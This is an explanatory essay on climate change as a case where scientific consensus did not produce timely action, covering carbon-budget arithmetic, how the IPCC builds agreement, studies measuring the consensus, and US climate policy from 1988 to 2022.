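# Climate change as a case where scientific consensus did not produce timely action, and what it suggests about AI risk

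## What is scientific consensus, and what would timely action on climate have been?

Climate change now refers to the warming of the Earth's surface that humans have caused since the nineteenth century, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius modelled the effect in 1896. In 1988 two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the published research for governments. In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which they later made the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Specialists came to agree almost unanimously that humans are warming the planet, yet yearly emissions rose by about half. This record interests people who worry about advanced AI because many of them hope that governments will act once the experts agree.

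To say the climate response was late, we need some idea of what timely action would have been, which we can estimate with a little physics and one short formula.

### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight heats the ground and the oceans, which release the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide (CO2) lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the infrared and sends some of it back down. When people add CO2 to the air, less heat escapes to space than arrives, so the surface warms until the two balance again. Methane, nitrous oxide and some industrial gases work the same way, and statisticians convert them into "CO2 equivalent" to get a single total. The Global Carbon Project's yearly assessment, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), projects that the air will hold 427.7 parts of CO2 per million this year, 54% above the pre-industrial level. That is more than at any point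 in at least two million years, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

Forests, soils and oceans absorb roughly half of the CO2 that people emit. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends far more on total emissions over time than on emissions in any single year. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science gives a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. This matches a rule of thumb in the summary of UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that five more years of emissions at current levels add around 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

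Halving emissions therefore slows the warming but doesn't stop it. To stop it, people must cut emissions to about zero, or balance what remains by removing CO2 from the air. Any temperature limit therefore also comes with a carbon budget, which is the total CO2 people can still emit and have a stated probability of staying within the limit. Cutting emissions is called mitigation. Adaptation, such as building sea walls or breeding crops that survive drought, helps people live with warming but doesn't reduce it.

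### What scientists can agree on

A scientific consensus is agreement among nearly all specialists on a stated claim, based on evidence they have examined. It matters which claim is meant, because climate specialists agree on some claims much more than on others.

Climate scientists agree almost completely on attribution, which means establishing how much of an observed change comes from human activity. GBH's *It's not too late to stave off the climate crisis* (2022) reports that the IPCC, in its latest round of reports, called emissions from fossil fuels the "unequivocal" cause of rising temperatures. Scientists also agree on the direction of the danger, but they give wide ranges for its size. The IPCC thinks it likely that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the planet by between 2.5°C and 4°C, and the harm at any given temperature also depends on ice sheets, harvests and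 how rich future societies are. Agreement on the cause does not determine which policy to adopt, because someone who accepts all of the physics can still prefer a carbon tax to subsidies, or nuclear power to wind, or think that people alive now should pay less for the benefit of people who will be richer.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk accepts mainstream climate science but criticises the movement around it. It complains that activists have extended the label "climate denier" from people who reject the greenhouse effect to opponents of the Green New Deal, an American programme of public spending on clean energy, and to advocates of nuclear power. It also calls temperature targets "fundamentally made-up", since the climate system has no threshold at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C. This is correct as physics. Diplomats wrote the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement in 2015, and UNEP treats each further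 fraction of a degree as an added risk. But a chosen target can still be useful for holding governments to their promises, and the essay concedes that defenders of the targets see them as a focal point for joint action.

Two terms from political science describe how expert agreement reaches governments or fails to. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share policy aims and beliefs about causes, and who advise governments. The political scientist Peter Haas made the idea prominent in 1992, using it to explain how states cooperate on technical problems. Partisan polarization is a growing gap between the positions of opposing parties' politicians or supporters. Where it takes hold, people may judge experts by which side they seem to be on.

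### A yardstick for "timely"

Suppose the world emits E tonnes of CO2 a year and cuts that amount in a straight line until it reaches zero after T years. On a graph the emissions form a triangle with height E and base T, so the total is E × T / 2. If that total is to use exactly the remaining carbon budget B, then

T = 2B / E

and the cut each year, as a share of the starting level, is 1/T, or E / 2B.

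For a 2020 start, the IPCC put the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes, with emissions of about 45 billion tonnes a year. It estimates that people emitted about 1,000 billion tonnes between 1990 and 2019. Adding that to the 2020 budget gives 1,500 billion tonnes for a 1990 start, when yearly emissions were near 27 billion. The Global Carbon Project puts the current budget at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion.

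| Start of cuts | Budget left for 1.5°C (billion tonnes CO2) | Yearly emissions (billion tonnes CO2) | Years to reach zero | Cut each year, as share of starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1,500 | 27 | 111 | 0.9% |
| 2020 | 500 | 45 | 22 | 4.5% |
| End of 2026 | 150 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 14% |

(The 2020 emissions figure is higher than today's only because the IPCC used an older and larger estimate of emissions from deforestation and other land use.)

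If governments had begun steady cuts in 1990, they would have had until about 2100 to reach net zero. Global emissions would now be near 18 billion tonnes a year, well under half their actual level. Starting today, the same goal would require every power station, car, ship and steelworks in the world to stop emitting CO2, or to have its emissions removed, by late 2033. UNEP has reached nearly the same answer. Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) reports that UNEP estimated last year's budget at 130 billion tonnes, which by the formula allows about six years. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that UNEP found only one pathway still within the budget, a steady fall from 2025 to zero by 2031.

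The formula also implies that each year of delay takes two years off T while emissions stay level, because a year at the full rate uses as much of the budget as two average years of the decline. Seven years of delay after 2020 should therefore have cut T from 22 years to eight. The actual figure is slightly lower, mainly because scientists have also lowered their estimate of the budget.

This calculation is crude. It assumes that emissions fall in a straight line, which doesn't happen in any economy. It also applies a carbon budget to 1990, although scientists only began to express climate goals that way around 2009. The 1992 treaty committed governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but didn't define the term numerically. The result also depends on the temperature limit. For an even chance at 2°C, the IPCC's budget in 2020 was 1,350 billion tonnes, which allowed 60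 years to cut emissions to zero from 2020 and would have allowed more than 170 from 1990. After subtracting the roughly 290 billion tonnes emitted since 2020, about 49 years remain, with a yearly cut of 2%. The world is therefore very late for 1.5°C and moderately late for 2°C. Whatever the limit, delay means that emissions must fall faster.

UNEP's benchmarks, which cover all greenhouse gases and use detailed models of the energy system, also show that delay increases the annual cuts required, though less steeply. If countries had started in 2019, cutting emissions by an average of 5.0% a year would have kept the world on course for 1.5°C with almost no overshoot (a temporary rise above the limit). Starting from 2025, they need to cut emissions by 5.7% a year (the range across models is 3.4% to 8.7%), and the overshoot would be larger. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that even on this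 "lowest possible" overshoot pathway, warming peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C in mid-century before it declines.

The decline depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, more than seven years' worth of current emissions. Planting forests already removes a good deal, though less than deforestation adds. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, currently remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, according to the Global Carbon Project. UNEP itself says that removal on the scale it assumes is uncertain.

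### Did the response fail?

In 1990 the world emitted about 38 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in CO2 equivalent, according to the IPCC. In 2025 it emitted 58.4 billion, give or take 5.5 billion. Nearly half of the CO2 that people have released since 1850 dates from after 1990, when governments already had the IPCC to advise them. This year's CO2 total will be the highest on record. In September the UN conceded that the world will pass 1.5°C, which Borenstein (2026) called a "strategic retreat" in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*. Anne Olhoff, one of the scientists behind the Emissions Gap Report, said "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions", as quoted in *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026).

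A serious reply is that the failure was partial. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Growth in CO2 emissions alone slowed more sharply, to 0.3% a year over the past decade. According to UNEP, forecasters expected 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100 when governments adopted the Paris Agreement; UNEP now expects 2.8°C if current policies continue. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported that UNEP gives the agreement a good share of the credit for both the lower projections and the spread of renewable energy.

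Clean energy is the best part of this case. The IPCC found that the unit cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, and solar and wind have since been built faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a new estimate that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. About half of the avoided emissions are in China. A country that cuts emissions now has far cheaper tools than it would have had in 1990, which could be an argument for having waited. But solar panels became cheap largely because some governments paid for them while they were expensive, so if every country had waited, far fewer cheap tools would be available now.

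How far warming projections have fallen depends on the baseline. For years many researchers treated a scenario known as RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although it assumed a six-fold rise in coal use per person by 2100, which Asterisk rightly describes as implausible. Anyone who compares today's outlook with that scenario credits policy with averting a future that was never likely. UNEP's yearly projections are a better guide because they start from governments' existing policies, but they also shift when the modellers change their methods. Projected warming under current policies dropped from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that drop to methodological updates.

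Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that the world would warm by 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their current pledges, up from UNEP's range of 2.3–2.5°C a year ago. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's latest report, blames the worse outlook mainly on policy reversals in the United States. The gap in 2035 between what countries have pledged and what a 1.5°C pathway requires is now 16 billion tonnes, down from 23 billion in last year's edition. Rogelj (2026) warns against treating this as progress, because the gap shrank when UNEP had to replace an unreachable pathway with one that allows more warming. Against the old pathway, the gap would be 25 billion tonnes.

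Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that models government policies, also judges that progress has stalled for five years in a row. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly more than the 2.6°C it projected in 2021–24. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion. According to Asterisk, fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and supply 87% now. Fossil CO2 emissions should fall by 0.4% this year, but the Global Carbon Project attributes much of that to the conflict in Iran and its effect on oil, and its researchers decline to say that emissions have peaked.

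Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, adds that CO2 emissions are above all the main scenarios that climate modellers have just drawn up for their next round of work, including the new "High" one. This counts against the view that the worst futures have been ruled out, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios have barely begun and land-use emissions, which jumped this year with fires in south-east Asia, vary a lot from year to year.

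Policy and cheap technology have slowed the growth of emissions, as the partial-success reading holds, most clearly in the years around and after the Paris Agreement, but the response was still not timely. The 1.5°C goal can now be met only by bringing temperatures back down after they exceed it. Staying below 2°C is still possible, but governments have not yet pledged enough to do it. UNEP's pathway requires emissions to be 24% below their 2025 level by 2035, and the new pledges would deliver a cut of 11–15% even if countries kept all of them.

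## How did the IPCC build agreement that humans are warming the planet?

When governments signed the UNFCCC in 1992, scientists had not yet shown that people had warmed the planet. The IPCC had reported in 1990 that more greenhouse gas would raise temperatures, but it thought the warming measured so far might be natural. A government that began cutting emissions then would have been acting on a prediction from physics. Scientists came to agree that humans were causing the warming over five more IPCC reports, through a procedure unusual in science because governments take part in it.

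### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC's members are governments, and unpaid scientists write its reports. Three working groups each write a volume, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation. The findings on how much humans have contributed to warming come from the first group.

Governments agree on an outline, a schedule and a budget. They and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), the bureau should look for a range of scientific views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, normally with two or more authors from developing countries. More than 200 authors spent three years on the latest physical science volume, which runs to over 3,000 pages (McSweeney, *IPCC*, 2021). They drew on more than 14,000 publications (IPCC, *Climate Change 2021*, 2021).

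Each volume goes through two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Review editors make sure the authors consider every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so a specialist who disagrees can at least get an objection and a written answer onto the public record. The 2021 volume drew 78,007 comments. Authors must also describe competing views that have significant scientific support.

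Governments "accept" the long report as a whole, without going through the text, but they "approve" its summary line by line, in a meeting with the authors, who are there to keep each sentence consistent with the chapters. Delegates talk until they reach a wording that no government blocks, without voting. Authors also settle their own differences by argument, a practice that Bommasani (2025) recommends to AI researchers in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Single words matter to the delegates because, as *The Politics of Approval* points out, the summary's sentences end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations.

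Authors sometimes have to revise a chapter afterwards to match the summary. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused Ben Santer, who led the attribution chapter of the second assessment, of corrupting peer review by changing the text after the governments had met. Santer made the changes in response to review comments, and the IPCC's procedures allowed them. The current rules require authors to list such changes in writing.

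IPCC authors use a standard vocabulary so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. The latest assessment uses the version set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). One scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. The other gives probabilities: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These probabilities are expert judgements, and when judging what caused the warming, authors have usually set them lower than their statistical tests alone would suggest, to allow for errors the tests can't detect.

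Chen, Rojas and colleagues acknowledge in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, that people tend to underestimate the probability of the IPCC's most likely findings and overestimate that of its least likely ones.

### From "natural variability" to "unequivocal"

| Report | Attribution finding | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The observed warming "could be largely due to this natural variability" | None |
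| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Rising greenhouse gas levels are "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the previous half-century | 66–90% (how the IPCC then defined "likely") |
| 2007 | It is "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since about 1950 | At least 90% |
| 2013 | It is "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of warming since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
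| 2021 | It is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | None, stated as fact |

The six statements answer different questions. From 2001 to 2013, the IPCC judged how probable it was that humans had caused most of the recent warming. Its 2021 headline finding was only that humans have warmed the planet, a weaker claim that is easier to state as fact. The IPCC estimated the amount separately. Between the second half of the nineteenth century and 2010–2019, humans probably caused 0.8°C to 1.3°C of warming, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. The sun and volcanoes probably changed the temperature by no more than 0.1°C either way. Since the measured warming was 1.06°C, the best estimate is that humans caused essentially all of it.

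The IPCC could move beyond its 1990 position largely because of fingerprint studies. Each possible cause of warming produces its own pattern of change. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas extra CO2 warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, the layer that starts 10 to 15 km up. Researchers compute the pattern for each cause with a climate model, then look for the combination that best fits the measurements:

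observed change = a × (greenhouse gas pattern) + b × (pattern of other human causes) + c × (natural pattern) + noise

The noise is the climate's natural fluctuation, such as El Niño, which researchers estimate by simulating centuries of climate with all outside influences held constant. If a is clearly above zero, they have detected greenhouse warming. If a is also close to 1, the warming in the models is about the right size. If no plausible mix of natural pattern and noise fits the measurements, researchers can attribute the change to people.

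The method has two weak points. If a model understates natural fluctuations, human influence will look more certain than it is. Different causes can also leave similar fingerprints. For example, the IPCC now thinks ozone loss caused most of the cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s, which makes that cooling poor evidence of the effect of CO2.

Later evidence reduced both problems. In 1990 the observed warming broadly matched the models' predictions but was small enough to be a natural fluctuation. By 1995 models that simulated the atmosphere and oceans together gave better estimates of natural fluctuations. Modellers had also begun to include the cooling effect of sulphate particles from burning coal, which helped explain why the world had warmed less than greenhouse gases alone implied. By 2001 researchers had a longer and more closely checked temperature record,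 as well as reconstructions of the past 1,000 years in which the twentieth-century warming looked unusual.

In 2007 the IPCC had evidence of human influence on individual continents, on temperature extremes and in the oceans, which had warmed to a depth of at least 3,000 metres. The ocean evidence is especially useful because the sea should have cooled if its heat had warmed the air. By the 2013 report, researchers had found and reduced instrument errors in the ocean data. By 2021, each of the last four decades had been warmer than any decade before it since 1850.

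The thermometer record also grew. Chen and colleagues note that the engineer Guy Callendar used fewer than 150 weather stations for his 1938 study of global temperature, while a benchmark study in 2006 used 4,300 and one recent dataset uses over 40,000. Several groups now calculate the global average independently. In 1990 the IPCC predicted that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely "for a decade or more", which was about right.

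### Climate sensitivity, where the range stayed wide

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the CO2 in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

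The difficulty comes from feedbacks. Doubling CO2 would by itself warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and changes in ice and cloud alter how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. If feedbacks account for a fraction f of the total warming, then the sensitivity S is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

S is 2.4°C when f is 0.5, 3°C when f is 0.6, and 4°C when f is 0.7. Equal increases in f therefore produce larger and larger increases in S, and for decades nobody could say precisely how clouds would respond to warming. McSweeney links the narrower range to a major 2020 study in which Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on how individual feedbacks work, on warming since the nineteenth century, and on climates of the distant past. Values of S that fitted one kind of evidence often conflicted with another.

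This history is some evidence that the IPCC's procedure doesn't produce false agreement. Under much the same rules, authors went from doubt to near-certainty about the cause of warming, yet they still reported a range for its eventual size in which the highest figure was three times the lowest. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues gave a less flattering explanation, that the range had become an anchor, which experts kept because changing an agreed number takes more justification than repeating it. Under either explanation, the procedure made the IPCC slow to narrow its range.

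### How many scientists agree?

An IPCC report records what a few hundred selected authors could agree on. Researchers have counted papers and run surveys to learn what other scientists think.

The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), analysed the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993–2003, found by searching a database for "global climate change". None disputed that humans are warming the planet. Three-quarters accepted it, explicitly or by implication, and the rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

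Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a short online survey for *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), and 3,146 responded. When asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. The share was 47% among economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, and 97% among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change. That last group had only 77 members, and a respondent who attributed a third of the warming to humans could also have answered yes.

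The best-known estimate of 97% agreement comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, by John Cook and colleagues (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991–2011. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Cook and colleagues excluded the last group and found that 97.1% of the remaining abstracts endorsed the view.

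Critics object to excluding papers that stated no position, because when those papers are counted, the share endorsing human-caused warming is about a third. The usual reply is that scientists don't restate what their readers already accept, just as few astronomy papers mention that the Earth orbits the sun. This is plausible, but the lack of a stated position can't prove it. Cook and colleagues had better evidence, because they had also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. For the 2,142 papers that authors rated, volunteers had found no position in 62.5% of the abstracts, but the authors reported none in only 35.5% of the papers. Many of the abstracts without a position therefore belonged to papers that took one. Among the papers that took a position according to their authors, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14% of the invited authors replied, so this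 check isn't conclusive.

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021), Mark Lynas and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Agreement was above 99% whether papers that take no position were counted as not rejecting the consensus or excluded, so the treatment of those papers matters less. A search of the full set for words that sceptics tend to use found 28 sceptical papers.

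A more serious weakness in Cook's figure is its broad definition of endorsement. Of the 3,896 endorsing abstracts, 2,910 only implied that humans were warming the planet, and just 64 said explicitly that humans had caused at least half of the warming. David Legates and colleagues made this criticism in 2013. The 97% is therefore much better evidence that humans are warming the planet than that they are the main cause. The economist Richard Tol also criticized the ratings and put the figure nearer 91%, though he said he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

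The best evidence for the stronger claim is *Consensus revisited* (2021), in which Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists. Of these, 91% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Agreement was 98.7% among 153 respondents whose record of climate publications the team had checked, and 100% among those with 20 or more climate papers in the previous five years. This also comes closest to measuring a scientific consensus in the strict sense, because many of the papers in the other counts are about crops, wildlife or energy, and the researchers who wrote them accept the human cause without having examined the evidence for it.

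The 97% figure has since become a standard message in experiments on public opinion. If anything, it slightly understates agreement among specialists today.

### Does consensus make the reports too cautious?

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that a panel seeking agreement tends to leave out what its members understand least, and that policymakers then mistake the range it reports for the full range of risk. Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.18–0.59 metres by the end of the century, but this excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because no model could represent it well. The top of the range was lower than the 0.88 metres projected in 2001, although scientists had become more worried about the ice.

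Later reports support the criticism. In 2021 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 metres under very high emissions and added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. It also became less confident that the system of Atlantic currents that brings warm water to Europe would not collapse this century. In 2013 it had put the probability of a collapse at no more than 10%. In 2021 it gave no probability and had only medium confidence that a collapse would not happen.

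In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues traced such underestimates to the culture of science. Scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic finding than for a less dramatic one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, since methods that avoid false alarms can produce more missed warnings.

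But the IPCC has also overstated some risks. In 1990 it projected 0.3°C of warming per decade under business as usual, and the world has since warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the projection assumed. The IPCC also had to retract a claim in its 2007 volume on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The criticism that the IPCC is too cautious is strongest for ice sheets and other poorly understood risks. Such caution does little to explain the delay, because governments were slow to act even on the central estimates.

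Defenders of the procedure reply that approval binds governments to the findings. Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal" in 2021, and Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it, according to the meeting record McSweeney cites. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a compromise that kept the word with a small editorial change. Ed Hawkins, an IPCC author, then told reporters that "every government agreed to that". In this case the governments' meeting produced a stronger sentence, and a delegation that has approved it can't easily claim in treaty talks that the cause of warming is unknown.

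But the commitment is political and covers only the findings. In December 2018, two months after governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. The reply also doesn't answer Oppenheimer's objection, because scientists, not diplomats, left the ice out of the 2007 range.

### Where the seventh assessment stands

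The rule that governments must agree has now delayed the next set of reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa describes how governments failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree when the three volumes should appear. Many governments want all three in time for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, which next concludes in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come later.

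Supporters of a slower schedule have a reasonable point. A scientific assessment need not follow a diplomatic calendar, and the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining timetables, which would bring out the last volume between September 2028 and July 2029. Under all four, two of the three volumes would come out too late for the technical phase.

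Governments met again online in early December and agreed on part of a 2027 budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to a later Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026). A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries could take part. Money is short, partly because the United States, which announced in January that it would leave the IPCC, has stopped paying. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had warned in April that all three volumes, which authors are still drafting, could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates this year.

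## What did the United States do as the agreement grew?

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave in Washington and a drought across much of the country, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. He also said he could link it to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". Few of his colleagues would have gone that far. The IPCC held its first meeting that November, and in 1990 it still said the warming might be natural. Hansen was ahead of the consensus and turned out to be right, but the senators had no good way of knowing that at the time.

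George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised two months later to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Once elected, he funded research, but his negotiators kept binding limits out of the UNFCCC. Under the treaty, rich countries only have to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Senate consented in 1992 by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify. Because the treaty required almost nothing of the country, the vote is weak evidence of early agreement between the parties. By 2000, US greenhouse gas emissions were about 15% higher than in 1990.

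### The refusals of 1993 to 2001

Bill Clinton, a Democrat, took office in January 1993 and within a month proposed taxing fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTU). He mainly wanted to reduce the budget deficit, and the tax would have raised around $70 billion over five years. It would also have made coal and oil more expensive while exempting wind and solar power. The House of Representatives passed it in May by 219 to 213, with no Republican votes.

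In the Senate the tax had to pass the Finance Committee, where Democrats held 11 of the 20 seats, so one defector was enough to stop it. David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support it. Clinton settled for an extra 4.3 cents a gallon in tax on motor fuel and, that October, a climate plan of mostly voluntary programmes.

In 1995 the IPCC found "a discernible human influence on global climate". Earlier that year, the countries in the UNFCCC had agreed that their next treaty would set new limits for developed countries only. On 25 July 1997, the Senate responded by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution urged the president not to sign any climate treaty that bound developed countries without also setting commitments for developing countries over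 the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy.

The Byrd–Hagel resolution didn't dispute the science. It called the exemption for developing countries "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change". Party division can't explain the vote either, because every Democrat who took part sided with every Republican. The 1993 tax supports the same conclusion. The parties split over it, but a Democrat cast the decisive vote in a committee his party controlled.

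The unanimous vote makes the Senate look more hostile than it was. The resolution wasn't binding, and some senators who wanted a treaty, including John Kerry, could support it as an instruction to bargain harder with China and India. Still, no senator was prepared to vote for the terms that US diplomats had already accepted as the basis for the talks.

Five months later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on those terms. It would have required the United States to cut its average emissions over 2008–2012 to 7% below the 1990 level. Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

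In early 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the past half-century. George W. Bush had promised during his campaign to limit CO2 from power plants. In March he dropped the promise and rejected Kyoto in a letter to four Republican senators, which repeated both Byrd–Hagel objections and also mentioned the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work, and in June the academy broadly endorsed it. Bush cited the academy in a speech within days but kept to his decision, which suggests that scientific doubt mattered less to him than the cost and the exemption for China.

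### Attempts at a cap

Supporters of mitigation in Congress next tried "cap and trade", in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, which companies can buy from one another. John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a bill to hold emissions at their 2000 level from 2010. The Senate rejected it in October 2003, 55 to 43. Six Republicans supported it and ten Democrats opposed it, so the parties had moved apart since 1997 but neither was united.

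They tried again in June 2005, adding support for nuclear power, and lost 60 to 38. The same day, after an attempt to kill it failed 53 to 44, senators adopted a non-binding statement that recognised a "growing scientific consensus" on the human role and called for mandatory limits on emissions. So at least some senators who accepted the science and the need for limits voted against the only limits proposed.

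By 2008 the IPCC had raised its judgement to "very likely". That June, Lieberman and John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, brought a stronger bill to the Senate floor. A motion to end debate got 48 votes to 36, short of the 60 it needed. Six absent senators said they would have voted yes, which would have made 54. They included McCain and Barack Obama, who were running against each other for president. Bush had also threatened to veto the bill.

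Obama's election removed the threat of a veto, and in June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill by the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. Unemployment was close to 10%, companies lobbied heavily on both sides, and the bill's supporters never found the 60 votes they needed in the Senate. In July 2010 the Democratic leader there, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote. The bill remains the closest the United States has come to a national limit on emissions.

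### Regulation, then subsidies

Presidents can also act under existing laws. The most useful one for climate policy has been the Clean Air Act of 1970, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate air pollution that endangers health or welfare. Massachusetts and other states sued the agency for refusing to apply the act to greenhouse gases, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in their favor. The Court held that greenhouse gases qualify as air pollutants under the act (Vergano, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over scrapping the ‘endangerment finding’*). The agency could still decline to regulate them, but it would have to give reasons grounded in science.

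By then the scientific evidence of danger was hard to dismiss. In December 2007, EPA staff emailed the Bush White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and officials declined to open the message. Under Obama, the agency issued the endangerment finding in December 2009, covering CO2, methane and four other gases or groups of gases. The finding became the legal basis for emission limits on cars and trucks, and the agency made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

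After Waxman–Markey failed, Obama relied on these powers. His Clean Power Plan of August 2015 set each state an emissions target for its power plants, which it could meet by replacing coal with gas, wind or solar. The plan aimed to cut the power industry's CO2 emissions to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. The IPCC had already called it "extremely likely" that humans were the dominant cause of warming. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan by 5 to 4, before any lower court had ruled on it. Donald Trump's first administration repealed it in 2019.

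The Court returned to the plan in *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022 and ruled 6 to 3 that the agency had lacked the power to make it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic and political importance. The majority held, without questioning the science, that Congress had not clearly allowed the agency to decide how the country generates its electricity.

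American power companies passed the Clean Power Plan's 32% target by 2019, eleven years early and without the plan, mainly because cheap gas and renewables displaced coal. Losing the plan therefore mattered less than both sides thought at the time. A tougher rule would have mattered more, but the 2022 ruling made one harder to write.

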